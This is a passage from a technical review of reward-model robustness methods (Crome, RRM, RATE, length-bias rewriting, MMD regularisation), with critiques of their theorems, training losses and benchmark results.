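A spurious feature can also enter through the list of good qualities. In the global warming example, Gemini listed a short introductory sentence acknowledging the question as one of the elements under Format. Only the chosen answer had such a sentence, and the prompt labeled which answer was chosen. The improved version therefore opens with one, and the reward model is trained to prefer that version. Elsewhere in the appendix, Srivastava and colleagues give a polite opening as an example of a spurious feature.

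### A theorem about recovering the true reward

In their June 2025 preprint, Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem. The 2026 conference version omits the theorem and leaves formal guarantees to future work.

The theorem assumes $k$ causal attributes $C_i$ and $\ell$ spurious attributes $S_j$, each of which is either $+1$ or $-1$. The true reward depends only on the causal attributes and their products:

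$$R^* = \sum_i \theta_i C_i + \sum_{i \neq i'} \theta_{i,i'}\, C_i C_{i'}$$

The true reward is a *sparse* polynomial, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. It can include products of causal attributes, so accuracy can be worth more in a complete answer, for instance. The learned reward can also use the spurious attributes, their products with one another, and their products with causal attributes. With 5 causal and 1,000 spurious attributes, it has more than 500,000 coefficients to learn, and at most 15 of them are nonzero in the true reward.

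Each of $m$ rewritten pairs flips one randomly chosen causal attribute and leaves everything else alone, so any term made up only of spurious attributes cancels. Let $F$ be the matrix with one row per pair and one column per term, which records how much each term changes. The lasso is a regression method that favours small coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Here it picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce the true reward differences $\Delta R^*$:

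$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_b \|b\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Fb = \Delta R^*$$

According to the theorem, the error is then, with high probability, at most

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_2 \le c\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains all the true coefficients except the largest ones, up to $k/80$ of them. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm. If the total number of attributes rises from 100 to 10,000, twice as many pairs make up for it.

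This would strongly justify Crome if its assumptions held. The most important assumption is that no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one. Srivastava and colleagues contradict this in an appendix to the same preprint, where they explain that changing a causal attribute can also change spurious ones. In the global warming example, improving accuracy lengthens the two descriptions from 49 words to 87. Length then no longer cancels out, and a reward model could predict the label from length just as well as from accuracy. The researchers give this as a reason for adding the tie pairs.

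The theorem also assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one attribute and that the size of every reward difference is known, whereas Crome's labels record only which version is better. The theorem covers training on rewritten pairs alone, but Crome also trains on the original pairs, where spurious features can vary between the two answers. Purely spurious terms cancel in the rewritten pairs, so these pairs contain no information about those terms' coefficients. The lasso sets the coefficients to zero because it penalises their size, but an ordinary reward model is trained without such a penalty on features like bold text.

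Even if the assumptions hold, the bound is very loose for a short list of attributes. With five attributes, $k/80$ is less than 1, so $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains every coefficient. The constant $c$ in the proof is $4\sqrt{2}$, which allows an error of more than $4.5\,\|\theta\|_1$, whereas setting all the coefficients to zero would give an error of at most $\|\theta\|_1$.

For longer lists, the proof has a gap. It requires $F^\top F/m$ to be close to the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. But each $C_i$ changes by 2 in only one pair out of $k$, so its diagonal entry is about $4/k$. Rescaling the columns would fix the diagonal, but it would also increase the correlations between columns and cancel the benefit of a large $k$. For example, if 95% of answers contain bold text, the column for accuracy and the column for accuracy times bold have a correlation of 0.9, however many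 attributes there are.

### What the rewrites change in practice

Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether the real rewrites introduce new spurious correlations. The two versions in a rewritten pair usually differ less in length than the two answers in an original pair, and the improved versions show no unusual shift towards greater length. GPT-4.1 mini rated answers for sycophancy on a five-point scale, and the improved versions scored about as low as the rejected answers they came from. These results suggest that the rewrites do not add length or flattery on average, but the paper reports no such check for lists, bold text or introductory sentences.

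### RewardBench results

The table compares average RewardBench accuracy for a plain reward model, RRM and Crome, all trained on UltraFeedback. The last four columns give Crome's lead over RRM, in points, for each section.

| Base model and type | Plain | RRM | Crome | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 | +0.42 | +1.25 | +12.44 | +7.12 |
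| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 | −0.93 | −3.32 | +10.92 | +1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 | −0.84 | −3.07 | +6.96 | +1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 | −1.11 | −0.99 | +6.49 | +6.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 | −1.95 | +6.25 | +7.50 | +6.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 | −2.23 | +4.28 | +9.93 | +10.03 |

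The Gemma-2-9B figures are averages over three training runs, and Crome's average score varied by less than 0.3 points between runs. The other models had one run each. An earlier workshop abstract by Srivastava and colleagues gives slightly larger leads, such as 13.2 points in Safety, which match the results of a single run.

Crome has the highest average in all six settings, mainly because of its Safety and Reasoning scores. It trails RRM in Chat Hard in three settings and in Chat in five. The rewritten pairs alone produce the gains. Without the tie pairs, the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model still led RRM by 13.5 points in Safety and 7.0 in Reasoning, but it trailed by 7 points in Chat Hard. RRM's off-topic answers are probably better training data for Chat Hard, where a polished answer may respond to a slightly different request.

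In one Safety example, a user asks how to plan a kidnapping. Crome scores the refusal higher, while RRM and the plain model score step-by-step instructions higher. Training on UltraFeedback does little to teach a reward model to prefer refusals, because when its prompts ask for something dangerous or illegal, the chosen answer is a refusal only 17.2% of the time. The improved versions of rejected answers were refusals 21.3% of the time, which Srivastava and colleagues offer as an explanation for the Safety gain. But the standard deviations were 9.5 and 13.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance, and they don't report how often the rejected answers were refusals before the rewriting. The appendix also labels its prompt for worsening answers "Non-Safety" and prints no counterpart for safety questions, so it's unclear whether or how answers to those questions were worsened.

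Much of Crome's lead in Safety disappears with better data. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts from Skywork, the plain model already scored 88.65 in Safety. Crome then led RRM by 1.2 points in that section and by 1.8 on average.

Crome's results on RewardBench 2 are more mixed. It scores 63.56 overall, compared with 61.97 for RRM and 57.97 for the plain model, and it leads RRM by more than nine points in both factuality and safety. In mathematics and precise instruction-following, however, it scores about two points below even the plain model, despite its Reasoning gain on the original RewardBench.

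Srivastava and colleagues tested length bias on 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. Crome got 83.1% right, RRM 68.6% and the plain model 65.3%. Nobody had specified length as a feature for Crome to ignore, so this is some of the best evidence for the approach. However, a refusal is usually shorter than a set of harmful instructions, so Crome's gain on Safety may explain part of the difference here too.

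### Choosing among several answers

For best-of-N sampling, Gemma-2-9B-IT answered all 2,985 RewardBench prompts. GPT-4, instructed to judge mainly by content, then compared the answers that different reward models had selected. The table shows Crome's results against the plain model.

| N | Crome's answer better | Plain model's answer better | Tie | Crome's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
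| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's win rate rises with N, but only because ties become rarer. When GPT-4 picks a winner, it picks Crome's choice about two-thirds of the time at every N. The results against RRM are almost the same, which suggests that RRM's choices were no better than the plain model's on these prompts.

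WildGuardTest contains harmful prompts, many of them disguised, along with benign ones. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the selected answer was harmful.

| N | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that Crome's advantage grows with N, the number of answers the reward model chooses from. But attacks also succeed more often as N grows, whichever reward model is used. Crome only slows this increase, so choosing from 32 answers with Crome is less safe than choosing from 2, despite its accuracy of 87% on RewardBench's safety section. Crome causes few extra refusals of benign prompts, with a rate of 6.0% for 32 answers compared with 5.8% for the plain model.

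On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Crome selected correct answers somewhat more often than the other two models, but all the accuracies were between roughly 85% and 89%.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to label preferences for three rounds of DPO. On AlpacaEval-2, the policy trained with Crome had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the plain model. RRM's raw win rate was slightly higher than Crome's, at 79.6% against 78.5%. Answers averaged 3,445 characters with Crome and 3,774 with RRM. In Liu and colleagues' DPO experiment, answers averaged 1,723 characters with RRM, so RRM's effect on length seems to depend heavily on the training data or the DPO procedure.

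### Whether the gain comes from the rewriting model

Crome might work by passing on to a smaller model what Gemini has already learned about accurate and safe answers, in which case the causal design would matter much less. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini as a judge on RewardBench. They also repeated the whole Crome procedure with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, in place of Gemini. All the Crome and RRM figures below come from single runs of the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model.

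| Section | RRM | Gemini as judge | Crome with Gemini | Gemma-3-27B as judge | Crome with Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.93 | 93.58 | 97.49 | 93.85 | 97.21 |
| Chat Hard | 72.04 | 69.08 | 72.70 | 66.45 | 68.75 |
| Safety | 73.78 | 86.28 | 86.96 | 86.08 | 83.51 |
| Reasoning | 87.36 | 90.91 | 94.55 | 85.45 | 91.13 |
| Average | 82.53 | 84.96 | 87.93 | 82.96 | 85.15 |

Both Crome models have a higher average than the model that did the rewriting, so Crome does more than reproduce that model's judgments. That model is fairly easy to beat, though, because the Crome models were also trained on the UltraFeedback labels, while the judges were given no rubrics or special prompts.

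The section scores are more informative about whether the Crome models copied knowledge from the rewriting models. In Safety, both rewriting models score about 12 points above RRM, and the Crome models score close to them, as copying would predict. Copying can't easily explain the Reasoning scores, where Gemma-3-27B scores below RRM as a judge but the Crome model trained on its rewrites scores almost four points above RRM.

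The choice of rewriting model still matters. With Gemma-3-27B, Crome's average lead over RRM falls from 5.4 points to 2.6, and Crome scores below RRM on Chat Hard. Gemma-3-27B has three times as many parameters as the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how Crome performs when the rewriting model is no stronger than the reward model.

Another comparison gave RRM up to 50% more training examples, to match the cost of the rewriting. The 600,000 rewritten answers cost about $120, compared with $300 for training RRM. RRM's average stayed at about 82.6, but the extra data contained no information from Gemini. A better control would be a reward model trained, at the same cost, on ordinary pairs of answers labeled by Gemini.

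The gain from rewriting with Gemini depends on the list of attributes, which the model chooses using its own judgement. When the rewrites instead varied attributes that are usually spurious (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice), accuracy on RewardBench was significantly lower. Gemini and Gemma-3-27B largely agree on the list. On 50 UltraFeedback questions, an average of 3.7 of the five attributes matched according to GPT-5.1, and 3.5 according to Gemini 3 Pro. However, two models can make the same mistake, and a model's own criteria don't always help it judge. In *C2* (2026), a reward model that reasons before giving its verdict became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself.

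## Rewriting an answer without changing its quality

Crome's improved and worsened answers train a reward model to respond to quality, but they don't directly train it to ignore anything else. To teach a model to ignore a feature, developers can build pairs of answers that differ in that feature but not in quality, and label each pair a tie.

### The tie loss

Crome uses the same loss for ties as RRM. If $d$ is the gap between the two scores, it is

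$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

This is the average of the losses for the two possible labels, as if one labeller had chosen the first answer and another the second. It is 0.693 at $d = 0$ and 1.127 at $d = 2$. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the push towards equal scores grows with the gap but stays below one half.

Near zero, the loss rises by only about $d^2/8$. In the first section's calculation, a bonus of 0.3 for bold text raised the share of bold answers from 10% to 69%. On a pair that differs only in bold text, the same bonus adds only 0.011 to the tie loss. Crome would discard this pair anyway, because its filter keeps a tie only if the first reward model gives one of the answers a probability above 0.7, which requires a gap of about 0.85. Training therefore corrects a small preference only on pairs where other differences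 between the answers already create a large gap.

Crome's full training loss adds the tie loss to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \ell_{\text{tie}}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The first sum covers the original and the rewritten pairs, and the experiments use $\lambda = 1$. Srivastava and colleagues print a minus sign in front of $\lambda$ in their June 2025 preprint, and the 2026 conference version still has it in both the main text and the appendix. Minimising that formula would maximise the tie loss, pushing the scores of tied answers further and further apart. They describe the term as encouraging a gap near zero, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint and not part of the loss they trained with.

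### Where Crome's ties come from

By default, Crome takes two answers to the same question and pairs them with an unrelated question. In an example from the paper, both answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, an English Renaissance comedy, and the new question asks how the serial-port standards RS232 and RS485 differ. One answer is longer and more detailed, but neither answers the new question, so they tie.

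RRM has similar ties, but Crome also builds them from its own rewrites. If an improved answer is also longer, it and the original are labeled a tie under an unrelated question, which counters a general preference for length. This step doesn't rewrite the answers again, so it can't introduce new errors into them.

As with RRM's ties, though, the model may learn to ignore irrelevant features only in off-topic answers. Srivastava and colleagues write that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the answer is relevant. That would leave its preference for bullet points unchanged among on-topic answers.

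They also tried content-matched ties, which keep the original question. A language model lists how the chosen and rejected answers differ in content, then rewrites the rejected answer to remove those differences while keeping its style. The rewritten answer and the chosen one form the tie. The same procedure can restore an answer that Crome deliberately worsened, and the restored version is then tied with the original. These pairs train the reward model against stylistic preferences between on-topic answers, which the irrelevant-question ties may not affect.

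Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the match in content is imperfect. If the rewritten answer still lacks a step of the explanation, the tie label trains the model to ignore that step. Adding content also changes the style. An added explanation makes the answer longer, possibly as long as the chosen one, and the pair then contains no information about length. Some stylistic features count as content, such as having an introductory sentence, which is one of the items on Gemini's list in the global warming example. A content-matched rewrite would probably add one, so the model couldn't learn from the tie to ignore introductions.

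The third option is a plain paraphrase, which should keep the meaning and change the wording. Wu and colleagues had used paraphrases to regularise reward models, which made the models more consistent on reWordBench and improved outputs when the models were used for alignment. They caution that a machine-written paraphrase is not strictly guaranteed to keep the meaning, although their small manual checks found the paraphrases reasonable. Crome's paraphrasing prompt has a different weakness, because it includes an instruction to maintain the style. Length, formatting and tone should therefore hardly change, although these are the features a developer would most like the ties to cover.

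### What the ties add

The table shows how many points the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model scores above RRM with each kind of tie. All versions also train on the improved and worsened answers.

| Ties | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
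| Content-matched | +3.4 | −5.3 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant question and content-matched | +4.6 | −1.1 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

Srivastava and colleagues write that every kind of tie outperformed having none, but in their results only the mixture in the last row did so on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Paraphrases and content-matched ties scored slightly lower than no ties on RewardBench, and irrelevant-question ties scored lower than no ties on reWordBench.

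Differences of about a point may not mean much. Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench is 9.1 points in the main comparison but 8.1 here for the same kind of tie, probably because the two figures come from different training runs. The larger differences are more informative. Irrelevant-question ties raise Chat Hard, the section where RRM's off-topic answers also helped most, by 7.7 points and barely affect the other sections of RewardBench. Content-matched ties add 3.3 points on reWordBench but lower Reasoning by 2.5. One possible reason is that a wrong solution, rewritten to match a correct one, may still contain a mistake, and labeling the pair a tie then trains the model to overlook it.

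### Accuracy on altered test items

Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues consulted them and rebuilt it from the description. The table shows how far the pairwise Gemma-2-9B version of Crome, with irrelevant-question ties, leads RRM on each of 23 transformations.

| Alteration | Crome's lead over RRM (points) |
|---|---|
| Four jailbreak instructions placed before dangerous requests | +50.7, +50.1, +28.0, +1.8 |
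| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | +24.5 |
| Random Twitter handle or web address added | +8.0, +6.9 |
| Spaces around punctuation | +7.8 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | +7.7 |
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true" added | +7.5 |
| Misleading comments in code, two versions | +7.0, +0.6 |
| Typing errors | +6.4 |
| Paraphrase | +5.6 |
| Conversion to speech and back | +5.3 |
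| Prompt in a letter-shift cipher, two versions | +5.0, +4.5 |
| Quotation marks added | +4.9 |
| Answer repeated in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, two versions | +3.6, +2.8 |
| Translation and back | +3.3 |
| Code compressed by renaming variables and removing spaces | −0.6 |
| Losing code appended to the winning code, and vice versa | −31.1 |

Three of the jailbreak instructions and the swapped formats contribute almost three quarters of Crome's average lead. Its median lead is 5.6 points, about the same as its lead on the unaltered items. The share of accuracy each model loses when the items change is a better measure of robustness. Crome loses 19.8%, RRM 21.5% and the plain model 21.8%. Most of Crome's advantage on reWordBench therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the unaltered items, and only a small part from losing less accuracy when they change.

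The results on swapped formats are the clearest sign of invariance, because Crome's developers did not target the boxes that mark RewardBench's correct mathematics answers. Crome leads RRM on the swapped items by 13.7 to 24.6 points across all six combinations of base model and model type. With a pairwise Qwen2.5-7B, the lead is 15.2 points, compared with only 1.4 points in ordinary Reasoning accuracy.

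Other results depend heavily on the model. With one jailbreak instruction, Crome leads RRM by 50.1 points in the pairwise version of Gemma-2-9B but trails it by 7.1 in the Bradley-Terry version. When code is appended, Crome trails RRM by 31.1 points with the pairwise Gemma model but leads by 19.8 with the pairwise Qwen model. Its average lead over RRM ranges from 3.0 to 9.1 points across the six combinations. The average lead was only 1.9 points when Srivastava and colleagues trained the models on Skywork data instead of UltraFeedback.

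The tie loss trains a skill close to the one RewardBench 2's ties section measures, yet Crome scores only 81.9 there, compared with 79.9 for RRM and 77.9 for the plain model. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome is slightly less accurate than both, at 74.0%, compared with 75.2% for RRM and 74.6% for the plain model. One would expect a small drop in accuracy like this from a model that has stopped using features the UltraFeedback labels partly reflect.

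### Rewriting for length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, name one feature a reward model should ignore, length, whereas Crome names none. They treat an answer as determined by its content and its length, and have GPT-4o-mini rewrite it in two ways. A content-fixed rewrite keeps the meaning and changes the length, such as by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. A length-fixed rewrite changes the content, such as by removing or replacing details, and keeps the length about the same. They sort answers into five length bins and treat any two in the same bin as equally long.

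Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one. They discarded the original labels and rescored the answers with a reference reward model, OpenLLaMA-3B. When the model scored a long answer $A$ above a short answer $B$, they shortened $A$ to the length of $B$ and checked whether $B$ now scored higher. They also lengthened $B$ to match $A$. They classified the original preference as length-biased if it reversed in more than half of these comparisons, and 47.4% of the preferences met this criterion.

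A new reward model is trained on data from these biased pairs. About half of the examples are comparisons in which the preference reversed, such as $B$ over $A'$. In the other half, an original answer beats a length-fixed rewrite with worse content. None of the 412,286 training pairs has a tie label. $A$ and $A'$ have the same content and should get the same score, but the model never trains on that comparison.

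Without ties, the method doesn't directly correct a length bonus that a reward model already has. If the model adds the bonus to a score for content, the bonus cancels whenever the two answers are equally long. For the same reason, training only on such pairs doesn't encourage a model to acquire a length bonus.

Kim and colleagues tested reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. An existing reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 24.9% of pairs. Fine-tuning it with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, left the figure at 24.8%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 49.3%, and training a reward model directly from OpenLLaMA-3B gave 50.8%.

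The next table adds the results of PPO. The win rates are against answers from Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy when the shorter answer is better | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Trained from OpenLLaMA-3B | 48.6% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |
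| Existing model, fully fine-tuned | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

Guessing would score 50% in both accuracy columns. The new reward models no longer favour long answers, but by these measures they can't tell good answers from bad ones. On RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, all the models average between 22% and 29%. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without compromising general performance, but the existing model was already at chance.

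The policies are much better than these accuracies would suggest. With the fully fine-tuned reward model, the length-controlled win rate nearly doubles, and the raw win rate rises even though the answers are about half as long. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gains, since ODIN's policy writes even shorter answers and wins far less often. The reward models must provide some useful signal that RewardBench doesn't measure, but the experiments don't identify it.

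The training data may also introduce a new shortcut. In slightly more than half of the pairs, the losing answer is a length-fixed rewrite by GPT-4o-mini and the winning answer is an original. A reward model could lower its loss on these pairs by scoring GPT-4o-mini's phrasing lower. Crome is less vulnerable to this because its rewritten answers win when the rewriting improved them and lose when it made them worse.

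### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

A language model that rewrites a text usually changes more than it was instructed to, as Gemini did in the global warming example. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures an attribute's effect on the reward despite these unrequested changes. It rewrites each answer twice and compares the two rewrites, so that the unrequested changes affect both sides of the comparison.

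Let $w$ be 1 if an answer $y$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. The simplest estimate from rewriting compares the original with its rewrite. For an answer with the attribute, this is

$$r(x, y) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

RATE replaces the original with a second rewrite that puts the attribute back:

$$r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

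For an answer without the attribute, the corresponding difference is $r(x, \text{Re}(y,1)) - r(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$. The average of these differences over all answers estimates the *average treatment effect*, which is how much the reward would change on average if the attribute went from 0 to 1 and all else stayed the same.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typing errors into the reviews that did. GPT-4o corrects such errors even when nobody asks it to, as one of their examples shows:

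| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | none | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | none | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference in average reward between the two groups of reviews both became increasingly negative as Reber and colleagues added errors, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

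They prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions, so GPT-4o must be as likely to correct errors when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The other is that these changes contribute a separate amount to the reward, whatever the value of the attribute:

$$r = g(w, z) + h(\xi)$$

Here $z$ is everything that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and $\xi$ is what it may change by accident. The single-rewrite estimate includes the difference between $h$ for the original text and $h$ for the rewritten one. In RATE, both values of $h$ come from rewritten texts, so their difference averages to zero.

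The first assumption is plausible for corrected typing errors but much less so for changes that accompany the attribute. Gemini made the global warming answer longer when making it more accurate, and it would probably shorten the answer if asked to make it less accurate. The second rewrite would then reverse the change in length instead of repeating it, so RATE would count the effect of length as part of the effect of accuracy. Reber and colleagues present their theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give correct estimates under some conditions, not as a guarantee for every attribute.

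They also applied RATE to several leading reward models. The plain difference in average reward gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the length bias others have reported may come mainly from comparing answers that also differ in other ways. The retrained version of FsfairX improved less on length than the plain comparison indicated, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

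These findings cast doubt on the 47.4% that Kim and colleagues report. Their test compares a rewritten answer with an original one, so some of the reversals may be caused by other changes that GPT-4o-mini made while adjusting the length. The bold-text results in the first section aren't affected, because deleting asterisks changes nothing else.

RATE only measures reward models, but its idea of rewriting an answer twice could also improve training pairs. Crome labels an original answer as better than its worsened version, and only the worsened version has the language model's habits. If Crome restored the worsened answer and used the restored version as the winner, both answers would have those habits. Srivastava and colleagues come close to this with their content-matched ties, which pair a restored answer with the original, and they cite RATE's findings as a reason for using these ties.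 The second rewrite isn't expensive. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### The earlier dispute over edited training data

Researchers had argued about the value of such edits in text classification before anyone applied them to reward models. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, changing no more than necessary. They then trained a small neural network to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

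| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Networks trained on only one kind of review learned associations that failed on the other, such as a link between a film's genre and the verdict. With both kinds in the training data, every genre appeared equally often with praise and with criticism, and the link disappeared. BERT, which was pretrained on large amounts of text, did better on the edited reviews. But on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, its score fell by more than 30 points when workers had edited the first sentence.

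When two workers revised the same review, the words they replaced or inserted overlapped by only about a quarter. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review, and the version in the training data depends on who edits it.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether edited examples improve a model more than the same number of ordinary ones. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' second task, made up of 1,700 originals and their edited versions. For comparison, they trained it separately on 8,300 unedited pairs and on the 1,700 originals alone. On sentence pairs from other sources, the model trained with edits did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs.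 Edited copies repeat most of the original's words, and the set with edits contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the unedited set of the same size.

The edits did harm on one test, in which Huang and colleagues used examples that end in an empty phrase containing a negation. The phrase doesn't affect the right answer, but the model trained on edited data did worse on these examples than either of the other two models. They suspect that the workers often wrote "no" or "not" to create a contradiction, which would have strengthened a shortcut already present in the original data. Crome could fail in the same way if Gemini kept improving answers with the same stock phrases. However, Crome scores 7.5 points higher than RRM on a very similar test with empty phrases in reWordBench, so there is no sign of this problem.

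*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers another explanation for the disappointing results. Several features of a text usually play a legitimate part in determining its label, and an editor may change only one or two of them. Suppose a review calls the acting superb and the plot gripping, and the editor makes it negative by changing only the remark about the acting. The gripping plot now appears in both a positive and a negative review, so a classifier learns that the plot doesn't matter. Crome has some protection because it rewrites five attributes separately and compares each rewrite with its own original. A quality that isn't among the five cancels out of the score gap, so these pairs don't teach the model to ignore it. The irrelevant-question ties can still teach the model to ignore that quality if the two answers differ in it.

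Minimal edits may not be the best choice. Howard, Singer and colleagues generated looser counterfactuals in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), which resemble the original review but differ from it in more than a few words. In some settings, training on these counterfactuals improved sentiment classifiers more than training on the human edits did. The benefit of more varied training text can apparently outweigh some loss of precision about what changed.

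Crome should also be compared with ordinary data, as Huang and colleagues did for their method. When Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on 50% more examples, its reWordBench accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.5%. Crome reached 73.7% with a third fewer examples than RRM had originally. The rewritten answers clearly improve accuracy more than additional RRM data does, though part of the gain may come from information about good answers that Gemini contributes.

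## Matching score distributions across feature groups

Rewriting methods depend on a language model that can change one feature of an answer and nothing else. Wang and colleagues doubt that this is possible for a feature like length, because it is very hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. Their method instead sorts the unaltered training answers into groups by the irrelevant feature, such as short and long, and penalises the reward model if the distribution of scores differs between groups. They call this a causal reward model, but several other methods have similar names, so "MMD reward model" is clearer.

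### Measuring the gap between two groups

Comparing average scores is the simplest approach, but it can miss differences. The scores {1, 4} and {2, 3} have the same average, yet a policy trained to find the highest score would learn to produce answers from the first group. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the gap between a learned reward model and a reference model, because comparing means misses differences among the highest rewards, which affect the policy most. Wang and colleagues use MMD to compare groups of answers.

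MMD asks how far apart the averages of some smooth function of the score can be in two groups. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\| \le 1} \big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim Q}[f(b)]\big)^2$$

A *kernel*, which measures how similar two scores are, determines which functions $f$ qualify. The Gaussian kernel of width 1 is $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. It equals 1 for identical scores, 0.61 for scores one point apart and 0.14 for scores two points apart. With a kernel, nobody has to search through functions, because the largest difference has a closed form:

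$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between groups. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

Suppose two short answers score 1 and 2, and two long answers score 3 and 4. Within each group, comparing every score with every score (including itself) gives the values 1, 1, 0.607 and 0.607, which average 0.803. The four comparisons between groups give 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is therefore

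$$0.803 + 0.803 - 2 \times 0.222 = 1.16$$

If the reward model lowered the scores of both long answers by 2 points, the groups would match and the estimate would be 0. For groups with scores {1, 4} and {2, 3}, the estimate is 0.57 even though their averages are equal.

The kernel's width has to suit the spread of the scores. If the long answers scored 11 and 12, the estimate would be 1.61, and moving them one point closer to the short answers would hardly change it, so the penalty would provide almost no gradient for training. Dividing all four original scores by ten reduces the estimate from 1.16 to 0.04, although the long answers still rank above the short ones. A reward model can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the differences between all its scores. The Bradley-Terry loss counteracts this because it rises as the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrinks.

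### The training objective

Wang and colleagues divide the answers into $M$ bins by the spurious feature and add the MMD between every two bins to the usual loss:

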